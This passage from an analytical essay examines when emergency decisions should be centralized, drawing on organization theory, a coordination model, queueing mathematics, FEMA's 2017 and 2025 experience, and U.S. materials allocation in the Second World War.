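The best-known version of this view comes from *Organizations in Action* (1967) by James Thompson, a professor of business administration and sociology. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, explain that Thompson classified interdependence by how work flows between units. In pooled interdependence, no work passes between units and each contributes to the whole separately, as when three regions clear their own roads. In sequential interdependence, one unit's output is another's input, so a crew can't install a generator until a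 driver has delivered it. In reciprocal interdependence, work goes back and forth and each unit must respond to what the other has just done, as a surgeon and an anesthetist do.

Thompson matched each kind of interdependence with a method of coordination. Standard rules are enough for pooled work, while sequential work needs a plan. Reciprocal work needs mutual adjustment, in which people keep changing what they do as they hear from one another.

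Thompson largely favored local groups over a central authority for the most tightly interdependent work. Nickols (2019), in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*, lists his claim that organizations try to put people who do reciprocal work in one group that is local and "conditionally autonomous", which presumably means free to run its own work within limits set by the wider organization. If such work still crosses group boundaries, organizations form a task force. A distant center can rarely provide this kind of direct contact, because it relies on reports that are already out of date. But it can bring the right people together and say who decides if they disagree. Thompson did not think contact alone was enough, since he also held that an organization with dispersed power can't act without an effective inner circle.

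The scale has a gap at its weakest level of interdependence when crises are concurrent. Two unrelated disasters that need the same ten crews pass no work to each other, so their interdependence is only pooled. Yet every crew sent to one is unavailable to the other, so they may need someone to rank their claims as well as a standard rule. Thompson did recognize that shortage has one related effect, since people tend to stockpile when supplies fluctuate. The Hills did this in the earlier example when they asked for nine spare generators.

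The scale also ranks interdependencies without measuring them. Victor and Blackburn cite two earlier critics who asked whether three pooled interdependencies are more or less than one reciprocal one. The question matters to a government facing several crises at once.

### Exceptions and the top of the hierarchy

Jay Galbraith's *Organization Design* (1974) explains that the more uncertain a task is, the more information people must exchange while doing it. In routine work, they follow rules and refer the occasional situation that no one foresaw to a superior, who can see how it affects other units. This works well as long as such exceptions are rare.

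Suppose five emergencies produce 200 questions a day and rules settle 90 percent of them. The other 20 go to the top. If the emergencies are so unusual that the rules settle only 60 percent, 80 of the 200 go to the top. Officials may also send up questions they could answer themselves because, as Thompson noted, people avoid using their discretion when they think a mistake would be serious.

Once the top is overloaded, Galbraith thought, an organization has two ways to reduce its need for communication and two ways to increase its capacity for it:

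- It can keep slack, such as spare stock or generous deadlines, so that one unit's trouble doesn't immediately become another's.
- It can create self-contained units, each with the people and equipment for its whole job.
- It can give the top better information systems and more staff to use them.
- It can let people in different units deal with each other directly, through liaison officers, task forces or teams.

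Each of the four options has a drawback. Self-contained units, for example, have to duplicate specialists, and sixteen incident management teams are few for fifty states. But Galbraith warned that an organization that chooses none of the four will get slack anyway, in the form of worse performance. In an emergency, this means that people wait, and waits can grow long even before decision-makers at the top are working at full capacity.

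Spare stock is an unreliable remedy in concurrent crises because they use it up early. Two fires that could have drawn on separate reserves in June may have to share one crew in September, so the two tasks now depend on each other even though neither has changed.

### Where to divide the work

Self-contained units work only if an organization can divide its tasks where the ties between them are weak. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the standard account of when this is possible. Simon imagined a perfectly insulated building whose rooms have good but imperfect walls. Thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. In his illustrative figures, heat flows at a rate of 100 between neighboring cubicles in the same room, but only 1 or 2 through the wall to the next room.

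If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in each room will reach almost the same temperature after several hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly one temperature. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable: each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one reading per room is enough to describe how the building will change.

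If regions hit by disasters were like these rooms, they could look after themselves in the first days, and a center would need only a few totals from each. For example, it could work with the number of spare generators in the Hills without knowing where each one was. Much of Hayek's concern about local knowledge would then no longer apply, because the center would seldom need the details that statistics leave out.

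Simon thought that few conceivable systems have this property but that many real ones do, including most organizations. He noted that consumption is an exception in the economy because it has strong links to most other parts and so doesn't fit into any one compartment. Electricity, fuel and telephones seem to be similar exceptions in a disaster. A hospital in one region rarely depends on a school in another, but both need power and a way to call for help when it fails. The case for a common decision-maker is therefore stronger for these few services than for the many activities that use them.

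### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied systems that are hard to divide, beginning with the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where much of the reactor core melted in 1979. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* distinguishes complexity from tight coupling. A system is complex if failures in different parts can interact in ways nobody expected. A system is tightly coupled if its processes allow little delay, slack or substitution, so failures spread. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because a missing teacher can be replaced and correcting a bad decision can wait.

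Tight coupling favors central decisions, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But complexity favors local decisions, because only the operators on the spot can make sense of small failures that combine in unexpected ways. Perrow thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to organize a system both ways at once. The only clear solutions he saw were to redesign systems with both properties, which would make them somewhat less efficient, or to give up the most dangerous ones.

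At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four alone. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had the insight that saved the rest of the core. This fits Perrow's point that the remedy depended on understanding the plant's condition, but it doesn't show that operators will generally understand it better than their superiors. The Fukushima accident of 2011 raised the same problem in the middle of a wider disaster.

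One of the four failures was in a newly installed safety device. Perrow cites Scott Sagan's argument that backups and safety devices can do more harm than good. So adding a second decision-making center may create unplanned interactions as well as redundancy.

Concurrent crises can push ordinary work toward Perrow's dangerous combination of tight coupling and complexity. They tighten coupling by removing slack, and they add complexity by bringing together tasks that have not interacted before. This is a good reason to use Galbraith's remedies early. A region with five days of hospital fuel is less tightly coupled than one with two, so it depends less on both fast central decisions and exceptional local skill.

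### When the parties want different things

Interdependence also differs from conflict. Victor and Blackburn describe a sales manager who wants to approve orders and a credit manager who wants to avoid bad debts. Both want to approve a reliable customer's order, but they disagree about a doubtful customer's. Each depends on the other to the same degree in both cases, so a scale of interdependence alone can't predict whether they will cooperate.

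Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, included both features in a mathematical model. It concerns a company with two divisions, but two regions deciding when to close their schools in an epidemic will serve as well. Each region has a date that suits its own conditions. Because families cross the border every day, both also lose if the dates are far apart. The payoff to the first region is

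π₁ = K₁ − (d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)².

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the dates on which the two regions close their schools, θ₁ is the date that would suit the first region if it had no neighbor, and *K*₁ is its best possible result. The first squared term is the loss from adapting poorly to local conditions. The second is the loss from coordinating poorly, and δ measures how much coordination matters relative to adaptation. The second region's payoff has the same form.

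Each region's official knows only her own region's conditions. She gives a weight λ to her own region's payoff and 1 − λ to the other's, where λ is between one half (no bias) and one (complete selfishness). Headquarters cares equally about both regions but knows neither one's conditions. The officials send messages that nobody can verify, and nobody can commit in advance to how they will act on them. Then either headquarters sets both dates (centralization) or each official sets her own after hearing from the other (decentralization).

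Suppose that the Coast ought to close six days later than usual and the Valley two days earlier, and that δ is 1. If headquarters knew this, it would have the Coast close 2.8 days late and the Valley 1.2 days late. The official on the Coast wants a date closer to six days late, so she has a reason to claim that her region needs ten. Headquarters knows this and discounts what she says. She can credibly convey only a range, and the ranges widen as conditions get further from normal, so headquarters learns least about the most unusual cases.

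If coordination becomes more important, headquarters moves both dates closer to the average, which is two days late. It then gives less weight to what each region's officials report about their own region. The officials expect this, so they exaggerate more and headquarters learns less.

The same change improves communication between the regions. An official who sets her own date tends to fit it too closely to her own region's needs, which gives her neighbor a reason to exaggerate to get her to change it. When a mismatch does great harm, she is already willing to adjust the date, so her neighbor has less reason to exaggerate. Headquarters always hears more of the truth than the neighbor does, but its advantage shrinks as δ grows and disappears in the limit.

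The model's formulas give the following results for sample values. The middle columns show how much an official would like to overstate her region's departure from normal conditions if her listener would believe her.

| Weight on own region (λ) | Importance of coordination (δ) | Overstatement to headquarters | Overstatement to the other region | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.25 | 3% | 16% | Separate regions |
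| 55% | 1 | 6% | 12% | Separate regions |
| 55% | 10 | 9% | 10% | Separate regions |
| 75% | 0.25 | 13% | 114% | Separate regions |
| 75% | 1 | 29% | 74% | Headquarters |
| 75% | 10 | 47% | 53% | Headquarters |

Alonso and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern, in which centralization does better only if coordination is important and officials are strongly biased toward their own region. If officials give their own region less than 17/28 (about 61 percent) of the weight, decentralization does better however important coordination is, as long as that importance is finite. Decentralization also does better at any level of bias if coordination matters little enough.

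In all six cases in the table, the better structure reduces total losses by less than 2 percent, but with completely selfish officials and δ at 1, headquarters reduces them by 8 percent. So in this model, reducing officials' bias can matter more than deciding who gives the orders.

The result is weaker when the two regions are unequal. If one region acts first, it can act in its own interest and leave the other to adjust, so centralization does better at any level of bias once coordination is important enough. The same is true if one region is larger than the other or has a much greater need for coordination. Decentralization still does better if the bias is small enough and the regions' sizes are not too different. These inequalities matter a good deal in practice because overlapping crises are seldom symmetrical.

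The model also assumes that headquarters is impartial, messages take no time, and nothing is in short supply, which limits what it can show about emergencies. The assumption about supply probably matters most. The two regions in the model gain by choosing similar dates, but two regions that want the last generator can't both have it, however candidly they talk. The model therefore suggests letting those involved make many of the decisions that need to match, but it doesn't weaken the case for ranking claims on shared supplies.

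The evidence from real companies is informal, and Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical study that had tested their predictions. They point to General Motors, where before 1918 division managers received a share of their own division's profits regardless of how the company did. The company later set up committees where divisions could exchange information, and paid bonuses that also depended on company-wide profits. Alfred Sloan, its long-time president, thought the bonuses had done almost as much as the committees to make decentralization work. Governments can't easily pay a mayor for the safety of the next town, but they can make grants depend on past help to neighbors.

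The model also helps explain some political disputes. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), an article about the research, describes the debate over American intelligence after the attacks of 2001. Congressman Jim Ramstad wanted an overall director to improve coordination, while the military consultant Joe Galloway thought some competition and independence was healthy. Both could have been right about coordination and still disagreed about how far each agency put its own interests first.

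### Five emergencies at once

Suppose the Coast, the Valley and the Hills now have five emergencies on the same day. The table sorts them by interdependence.

| Emergency | Interdependence | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| A forest fire in the Hills that local crews can handle | Pooled, with no shortage | The fire chief in the Hills |
| Hospitals in all three regions without power, and too few generators | Pooled, with a shortage | A common decision-maker for the generators |
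| Fuel that must go from one port to depots and then to hospitals | Sequential | One scheduler for the route |
| A cracked dam above towns in the Valley | Reciprocal | A joint team at the dam, with one member who can settle disagreements |
| An infection that crosses the border between the Coast and the Valley | Reciprocal | The two regional health officers, in direct contact |

The fire chief doesn't need anyone's permission, and sending her questions to the capital would only add to the load there. If the fire grows and she asks for outside crews, her emergency becomes more like the second one, because others may want the same crews. An emergency's size can therefore matter more than its type.

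The dam engineers can't choose how much water to release until they know which towns are empty, and the police can't choose which towns to empty until they know how much water is coming, so the two groups need to sit together. The common decision-maker can send them buses, but she would do harm if she insisted on approving each gate opening.

The health officers are roughly in the position Alonso and colleagues describe. If they are fairly even-handed, they should set their own closing dates after talking to each other. If each cares almost entirely about her own region and a mismatch would spread the disease, a national officer should set both dates. A national officer should also set them if the Coast is much larger and likely to act first.

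Some of the five are linked, because generators and buses both need fuel. If the port scheduler serves depots in order, a hospital may get a generator but no fuel to run it. The person who allocates generators should therefore also set fuel priorities, and the scheduler should arrange the deliveries. The dam and the infection are also linked, because people who leave the Valley may carry the disease into crowded shelters on the Coast. So the dam team needs to consult the health officers about shelters, but neither needs to take over the other's work.

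A common decision-maker therefore controls the generators, the fuel priorities and perhaps the buses. Most other decisions can stay where they are. This is far less centralized than putting one person in charge of everything, but more centralized than three regions that have only loosely promised to help one another.

### Discovering the links too late

The weak point in this procedure is that people often discover which tasks depend on one another only during the crisis. FEMA learned only during a crisis that its Caribbean supply bases couldn't back each other up. The designers of Three Mile Island had not foreseen that pockets of steam could mislead the operators. Even someone who sorted the five emergencies carefully might have missed the shelters.

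*Simon on complexity* (2013) raises a related doubt about near decomposability. In a nonlinear system, small initial differences can lead to large differences later, which makes it hard to disentangle the influence of one part on another. Heat passes through the walls of Simon's building in proportion to the temperature difference, but a levee may keep two towns' problems completely separate one day and break the next.

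Defenders of the conditional view can reply that the assignments should be provisional. Local officials would decide by default, someone would be assigned to look for links between crises, and certain decisions would pass to a common decision-maker when, say, fuel fell below three days' supply. This should work reasonably well for links that develop gradually. It also makes sense to start with separate decisions where mistakes are easy to undo, and with joint decisions where mistakes are hard to undo, as at the dam.

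But a handover in the middle of a crisis takes time and may start a quarrel. Perrow's entry describes Lee Clarke's study of a dioxin-contaminated government building in Binghamton, New York. Even with only one building affected, the organizations involved fought over the cause, the risk, the responsibility and the control of the cleanup. The 2008 model can't show whether a late handover would be worth the trouble, because it assumes that nobody can transfer decision rights after learning the local conditions.

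Someone must also decide whether two tasks are linked. A center that wants more authority has a reason to overstate the links, and a region with spare generators has a reason to deny them. An arbitrator whom all sides had accepted beforehand could settle such disputes more fairly than either, but she would first have to learn of the link.

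## When a single decision-maker becomes overloaded

A single decision-maker can settle only so many questions in a day, even if she knows exactly which tasks depend on one another. The rest have to wait, like the exceptions that pile up at the top of an organization in Galbraith's account. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how long they will wait.

In the simplest queue, cases arrive at random around a steady average rate, and one server deals with them one at a time. The work that each case needs also varies at random. As long as the server can settle more cases than arrive, the mean time from a case's arrival to its settlement is

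mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals).

Suppose that ten local offices can each settle one case a day and that each receives 0.9 a day. A case then takes 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 days on average. If a central office that can settle ten cases a day receives all nine daily cases instead, a case takes 1/(10 − 9) = 1 day on average. The central office and the local offices are all busy 90 percent of the time.

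Part of the gain comes from the central office working on each case ten times as fast. The rest comes from sharing a queue, so that nobody sits idle in one town while cases wait in another. Sharing matters more, since a case still takes only about 1.7 days if the center consists of ten officials who work at the old speed but draw on one queue. Those officials need a common list of cases, but not a single decision-maker.

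If the central office can settle only eight cases a day, its backlog grows by about one case a day without limit. Starting with no backlog, it would run for more than two months before a new case had to wait ten days, the normal time at the local offices. So even an overloaded center may do better than local offices in a short emergency. After a year, though, it would have about 365 cases waiting, and a new one would take more than six weeks.

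The central office performs as well as the local ones if it can settle 9.1 cases a day, so a merger can lose 9 percent of the combined capacity without doing worse. The dispute is therefore about whether the center's capacity grows with its responsibilities. A center can hire more clerks as its work increases, but a minister who decides every case herself has the same number of hours however many offices report to her.

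### Pooling a part of the capacity

A government can also leave most of its capacity in local offices and keep a small reserve for whichever office has the longest queue. Xu's MIT master's thesis, *On the Power of Centralization in Distributed Processing* (2011), calculates how much such a reserve helps. The thesis deals with computer servers, but the mathematics also applies to other kinds of work.

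In Xu's model, many stations receive cases at the same average rate. The load, λ, is the rate of arrivals as a share of total capacity. A fraction *p* of the capacity goes into a common pool, which always serves a station with the longest queue. The rest stays with the stations, which can't help one another. As the load approaches 1, the average number of cases waiting at a station grows like

ln[1/(1 − λ)] / ln[1/(1 − *p*)],

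which is the logarithm of 1/(1 − λ) to the base 1/(1 − *p*). With no pool, it grows like 1/(1 − λ).

Suppose the stations pool a fifth of their capacity, so the base is 1.25, and the load rises from 99 to 99.9 percent. According to the formula, the average queue grows by only about ten cases, whereas without the pool it becomes about ten times as long.

The formula describes the limit and overstates the queue at ordinary loads. Xu's exact solution for a very large number of stations gives the following averages.

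| Load | Cases waiting per station, no pool | With 5% pooled | With 20% pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 99% | 99 | 24 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 59 | 19 |

The pool has this effect because it serves long queues almost as soon as they form. At a load of 99 percent, hardly any station has 40 or more cases waiting when 5 percent is pooled, compared with about two thirds of stations when there is no pool.

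The same mathematics describes a decision-maker who controls all the capacity but seldom knows where people need it. With probability *p* she has an up-to-date list of queue lengths and serves the longest queue. Otherwise she picks a station at random, and wastes the effort if nobody is waiting there. In this model, having an accurate list one time in twenty cuts the average queue from 99 cases to 24. That is encouraging for a center with poor information, though in the model it only has to learn the length of each queue.

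Forecasts can help as well. Spencer, Sudan and Xu (2014), in *Queuing with Future Information*, modeled an official at one station who can send a limited share of her cases to a fast outside helper. If she can't foresee what is coming, her queue grows with the same logarithm. If she knows all future arrivals and service times, its average length stays within a fixed limit, which is four cases when the helper can take a fifth of the full load. In the limit, she does equally well if she can see only a certain distance ahead, but that distance increases with the load. A hurricane forecast gives an emergency manager a rough version of this advantage.

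These results assume that the stations are alike, that their cases arrive independently, that the pool can start on any case immediately, and that total capacity exceeds total demand. Several of these assumptions fail in disasters. A storm increases demand in neighboring places at the same time, and a crew in Texas can't start work in Puerto Rico within the hour.

Politics may cause some shared pools to fail. If help goes to the longest queue, local officials have a reason to exaggerate their queues and less reason to shorten them. The pool's manager may favor places whose votes she needs. She may also start using her staff to check the stations' work instead of helping with it.

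Requiring central approval sends every case through a second queue after the local one, whereas Xu's pool works alongside the stations. If the ten local offices still take ten days and each result then needs approval from a center that can handle ten cases a day, a case takes eleven days. If the center can approve only eight a day, the backlog grows without limit, however quickly the local offices work.

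### FEMA in 2017

FEMA's national workforce resembles Xu's pool, since the agency sends it wherever a disaster exceeds what a state can manage. In 2017, Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria overlapped with the California wildfires. FEMA had begun the season with nearly 30 percent of its disaster workforce already assigned to smaller disasters, and total staffing was at 86 percent of its target for the year. From late August to mid-November, 13 of its 23 specialist groups spent at least 45 days with a quarter or less of their proper staffing.

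FEMA expanded some of its capacity quickly. It raised the number of people answering survivors' calls from 590 to a peak of 7,377. It borrowed 4,063 employees from other federal agencies, more than three times as many as after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and hired 4,095 residents of the stricken areas. It also closed nine field offices that were working on older disasters. Of the 298 people this freed, 61 percent were working on the hurricanes within 15 days.

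Most of the borrowed employees did work that needed little training, but experienced managers were much harder to find. A pilot program brought in emergency managers from states that the storms had missed, but it supplied only 30 people, partly because contracts and security clearances took time. FEMA issued more contract actions in three months than in an entire previous fiscal year, which strained its contracting staff. It also struggled to process security requests for the contractors it hired.

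The 2017 season therefore gives mixed evidence that capacity grows with remit. FEMA's capacity to answer phones grew more than tenfold within a few months, but its capacity to lead a response on the ground barely grew. FEMA had to make up some of that shortfall by promoting people to jobs beyond their experience and sometimes beyond their ability. The phone expansion also fell short. E&E News, using GAO call data, reported that FEMA received 4.8 million calls over 64 days that season and missed 47 percent of them.

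Puerto Rico fared worse than Texas or Florida in the 2017 hurricanes. GAO's *2017 Hurricanes and Wildfires* (2018) attributes part of Puerto Rico's trouble to staff shortages caused by overlapping disasters. In Texas, Florida and California, officials who had trained together for years could settle many problems among themselves. Federal Times quoted GAO's Chris Currie describing Puerto Rico as a case of "everyone being overwhelmed". The territory's government and FEMA were both overloaded, so FEMA turned to the Defense Department for far more help than in any earlier disaster.

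It is hard to tell how much of this happened because Maria came after other hurricanes. The federal government had about as many people in place per resident before Maria as before Irma. According to GAO, it had 16,639 people in Florida on the eve of Irma's landfall there and 2,763 in Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands on the eve of Maria, and Florida has between five and six times as many residents. The response in Puerto Rico would also have been difficult for an agency with no other disasters to handle, because the territory was $74 billion in debt, had a badly maintained power grid, and lost the use of every airport and seaport after the storm.

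In a press release, *2017 Hurricane After-Action Report* (2018), FEMA rejected news stories that it had failed, saying it had overcome complex challenges with innovative methods. Yet in its recommendations it accepted that it had been doing too much. It proposed that states manage the response to small disasters themselves, with federal money but fewer federal staff, so that its people would be free for catastrophes. In queueing terms, this reduces arrivals at the center without requiring faster work there. It depends on the states being able to manage the response, and Puerto Rico in 2017 was a reminder that some governments can't.

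### The $100,000 approval rule

In 2025 the government did nearly the opposite. On June 11, Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, ordered that she personally approve any grant or contract award above $100,000 in her department, which includes FEMA. The earlier reviews stayed in place, so the order added a queue at the end of a process that already had several.

The Democratic minority staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee published an analysis of the rule in March 2026. Whistleblowers had given them the internal list tracking FEMA's requests to the secretary. It contained 1,062 requests, nearly all from between June 11 and September 8. By September 8, she had approved about 13 percent of them, after an average of three weeks.

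By these figures, about twelve requests arrived each day while she approved one or two, so the backlog kept growing. The three-week average also understates the problem because it excludes requests that were still waiting. The analysis comes from the secretary's political opponents, and the list may have missed some approvals, but the backlog would have grown even if she had approved four times as many requests as the list shows. FEMA was also only one of the agencies whose spending she had to approve.

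The rule had its first big test within a month, when flash floods struck central Texas on July 4 and killed 138 people. The governor asked for federal help on Saturday evening, the day after the floods, and President Trump declared a disaster on Sunday. According to a Washington Post report in The Spokesman-Review, FEMA received the department's approval on Monday afternoon, and three search and rescue crews arrived on Tuesday. "We honestly have our hands tied on a lot," one official said. It is unclear how much this delay mattered, since most deaths in a flash flood usually occur in the first hours.

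The harm to survivors seeking aid is easier to see. NPR's *DHS took 5 days to fund Texas flooding hotline, federal records show* uses public contract records and FEMA's call logs to show that the department let funding for call center staff lapse and took five days to restore it. E&E News compared the result with the 2017 hurricanes, when FEMA received about 75,000 calls a day and missed 47 percent. During nine days of the Texas floods, it received fewer than 9,000 a day and missed 58 percent. FEMA did worse with less than an eighth of the demand, which suggests that the problem was too few staff rather than too many calls.

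The department denied that the rule had slowed anything. Its spokeswoman, Tricia McLaughlin, said the secretary reviewed every contract within 24 hours, and the department said it had responded urgently to every call. Noem dismissed a newspaper report about the missed calls as fake news. In December she told Congress that FEMA was deploying resources twice as fast as in the past. These statements are hard to reconcile with the contract records or with Noem's memo, which reserved at least five days for her review. In April 2026, GAO found that Texas flood survivors had faced long waits on the helpline and that many couldn't reach anyone.

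Noem also defended personal approval on the more serious ground that it ensured accountability, according to Environmental Health News' *Texas flood response prompts scrutiny of FEMA delays and leadership*. This is Hamilton's argument that the public should know whom to blame. A careful review can also prevent expensive mistakes. But once a queue has formed, each review delays every request behind it, including urgent ones that nobody would refuse. A ten-minute review by the secretary may be worthwhile by itself and still do more harm than good if a thousand requests are waiting.

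An overloaded approval process also encourages people to avoid it or to seek favors from whoever controls it, and those favors matter more when everyone else has to wait for weeks. The minority staff cite reports that the department's agencies began issuing many more contracts worth $99,999. They also cite a ProPublica investigation that found Noem had sped up more than $11 million in funding to restore a pier in Naples, Florida, after a major donor contacted her.

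After Hurricane Katrina, Congress barred the secretary from substantially reducing FEMA's authority or its ability to do its job. The Democratic staff also argued that the rule violated this law, though that is their interpretation and not a court ruling.

Noem lost her post in March 2026. At his confirmation hearing, her successor, Markwayne Mullin, called her contract-review rule "micromanaging" and "unrealistic" (Washington Examiner, *Markwayne Mullin’s DHS throws out Noem’s controversial contract bidding process*, 2026). He rescinded it on April 1, soon after taking office (The Daily Record, *DHS cancels policy requiring secretary to review contracts over $100,000*, 2026). On a visit to North Carolina, he said the department needed to clear the backlog before hurricane season (GovCIO Media & Research, *DHS Secretary Touts New Contract Review Policy*).

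Mullin kept some central approval. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project relays a report that staff at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, another of the department's agencies, now need top-level approval only for contracts of $25 million or more. A higher threshold lets the secretary keep the largest decisions and leave most of the others to officials below. Suppose a secretary can settle 1.5 requests a day and wants to settle each one an average of two days after it reaches her. By the queueing formula, she can take only one request a day. If twelve a day arrive at the department, officials below her must settle the other eleven.

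Later evidence makes Noem's reviews harder to judge. In June, Mullin told a House committee that he had canceled most of the contracts that were awaiting approval when he arrived, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Chief Mullin Says He Canceled Most Contracts Left by Noem* (2026). Many of them may have been wasteful and deserved the scrutiny. They could equally have waited until nobody needed them, or the new secretary may have wanted to spend the money differently. Mullin let contracts already in force continue while the department's inspector general reviewed them.

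## Sharing out scarce resources: economic mobilization in the Second World War

After the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, its government had to divide a limited supply of metal, machinery and workers among programs that their managers all called urgent. The Army wanted tanks, the Navy wanted destroyers, the Maritime Commission wanted cargo ships, and the country's allies wanted supplies of all kinds. Over the next two years, officials tried several ways of ranking these claims. One required central officials to judge thousands of separate requests, much as Secretary Noem's approval rule did in 2025.

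Money had stopped limiting anyone. Congress appropriated almost $100 billion for the war within six months and another $60 billion in the next four. In the first half of 1942, government buyers signed war contracts worth more than the whole economy had produced in its best year, according to *Defensive War*, part of an official history that the Bureau of the Budget published in 1946. (The bureau had helped design many of the wartime agencies, so its praise for them calls for some caution.)

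Buyers who thought only of their own programs interfered with one another's work. Cargo ship construction took steel from the Navy, and rubber plants took valves from escort vessels. The officials in charge of tanks did not know that the country needed locomotives more, so locomotive works switched to making tanks.

### Ratings that lost their meaning

Under the earliest method, which began in 1940, officials rated orders A, B or C, with ten grades within each letter, and manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first. A contractor with an A rating could use it to order any material he thought he needed for the job.

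Grading orders by priority worked only while few had the top grade. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) explain in *The Paradox of Planning* that officials tended to give every contract an A-1, because then nobody could blame them if one was late. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and it later added AA and AAA.

Suppose a mill can make 100 tons of steel this month and has top-rated orders for 150. The mill can no longer use the ratings to decide which 50 tons should wait. A new grade for the most urgent 60 tons solves the problem only until the other buyers obtain it too. Ratings also had no expiry date, so old ones kept their place in the queue. People began to call a rating a "hunting license" because it let a manufacturer look for metal but did not guarantee he would find any. In June 1942, Washington received as many as 130,000 applications for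 ratings in a week.

By then the War Production Board was responsible for sorting this out. President Roosevelt had created it in January and given its chairman, the former Sears executive Donald Nelson, all his powers over industry. In June, Nelson made a new system, the Production Requirements Plan, compulsory. Each metal-using plant reported its orders, its stocks and the metal it needed. The Board added up the reports and told each plant how much it could buy.

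The plan kept steel from going to plants that were too short of copper to use it, and the reports exposed large hoards. But the makers of parts seldom knew which weapons would use their parts, so they could not say how urgent their orders were. Opponents pointed out that a single lost form could close a plant that made an essential part for a bombsight. The Board also had too few staff to run the plan, and it announced a replacement after five months.

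### The feasibility dispute

No method of sharing resources could work if the programs together required more than the country could produce. In January 1942 the services' programs for the year came to about $60 billion, while the Board estimated that at most about $40 billion was feasible. The main critics of these targets were Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan, economists at the Board, where Nathan led the Planning Committee. Michael Edelstein's *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) describes how they compared the military's demands with estimates of national output and the labor force.

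An impossible production target can reduce output. Suppose there is enough steel for 60 ships and the yards start 100. If every ship gets an equal share, work stops on all of them at three-fifths built, and none is finished. Something like this was happening in 1942. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the Budget Bureau's history, reports that investigators found steel in some shipyards that nobody could use for 18 months, while the Navy badly needed escort vessels to fight submarines. Factories were ahead of schedule on the easy items and behind on the hard ones that had to go with them.

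On October 6, Nathan told the Board that the 1943 programs, totaling $115 billion, were impossible. General Brehon Somervell, the Army's chief supply officer, wanted the Board to reject and suppress the economists' findings, according to the Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of a book about the dispute. He lost, and in the compromise that HistoryNet describes, the military conceded that its goals "ought not be far in front of estimated maximum production".

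The target for the Army's 1942 supply program fell from $62 billion in February to $38 billion at the end of May and $31 billion in November. The Army received roughly that last amount, but the year was nearly over when the November target was set, so it largely reflected what had already been delivered.

American industry produced about 10 percent more in 1942 than the economists' theoretical maximum. That would be about $44 billion, still far below the $60 billion the services had wanted. The estimate was accurate enough to show that cuts were necessary, but not to settle an argument over the last few billion dollars.

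Nelson asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to revise the program, so the economists did not decide what to cut either. *Coordinating the War Agencies*, another part of the official history, points out that a chairman who chose between planes and tanks would have been choosing what kind of war to fight. Even the Board's top officials usually did not know the strategic plans. They could tell that the Army had ordered more bombs than its bombers could carry, but not whether it needed the bombers.

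### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who joined the Board in September 1942, devised the replacement for the plant-by-plant system, drawing partly on the British method of allocating steel. His Controlled Materials Plan covered only steel, copper and aluminum, because he expected the rest of war production to adjust to the allocation of these three metals. The Board announced the plan on November 2, 1942, put it partly into effect on April 1, 1943, and made it compulsory on July 1.

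The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) gives the instructions to industry. Claims went up to the Board and metal came down again in six steps:

1. Each main contractor listed the metal that its product required, including scrap, and how many months before completion it had to arrive.
2. A claimant agency, meaning a government body responsible for a group of programs, added up these lists and sent the total to the Board. There were seven such agencies at first, including the War and Navy Departments, and fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).
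3. The Board compared all the claims with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed amount for the quarter.
4. The agency cut its programs to fit and divided its metal among its main contractors.
5. The contractors passed on part of their metal to subcontractors, with a number that identified the program and the month.
6. The mills filled orders that carried such numbers and reported what they had shipped. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

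Agencies had representatives on the committee that considered the claims in the third step, but its chairman, Eberstadt, made the decisions. Manufacturers of goods with many kinds of buyers were an exception to the procedure and got their metal directly from the Board.

In a hypothetical allotment, an agency wants 400 ships, each of which takes 2,500 tons of steel, so it asks for 1,000,000 tons. The Board gives it 85 percent, which was the average for carbon steel in the last quarter of 1943. With 850,000 tons, the agency can build 340 ships. It may choose which 60 to drop, or find a design that uses less steel. It gives one shipyard 125,000 tons for 50 ships. The yard keeps 110,000 of those tons for hulls and passes the other 15,000 to a boilermaker, who passes 3,000 of those to a maker of tubes. If the agency later wants ten more ships from the same yard, it must take 25,000 tons from another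 yard or persuade the Board to take them from another agency.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff give the actual totals for that quarter. The steel figures are in millions of short tons (2,000 pounds each), and the others are in millions of pounds.

| Metal | Agencies asked for | Board allotted | Agencies passed on to main contractors | Estimated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 19.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 15.4 |
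| Alloy steel | 2.94 | 2.61 | 2.42 | 2.41 |
| Copper | 450 | 364 | 331 | 345 |
| Aluminum | 803 | 728 | 686 | 782 |

The Board allotted about 9 percent more carbon steel than it expected the mills to make, perhaps to keep them under pressure.

### Why fixed quantities held

An official who issued a top priority rating gave up nothing, because the delay fell on somebody else's order. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, an admiral who gave more steel to one shipyard had less for the others. This gave him a reason to use what he knew better than the War Production Board, which was how urgently each of his ships was needed.

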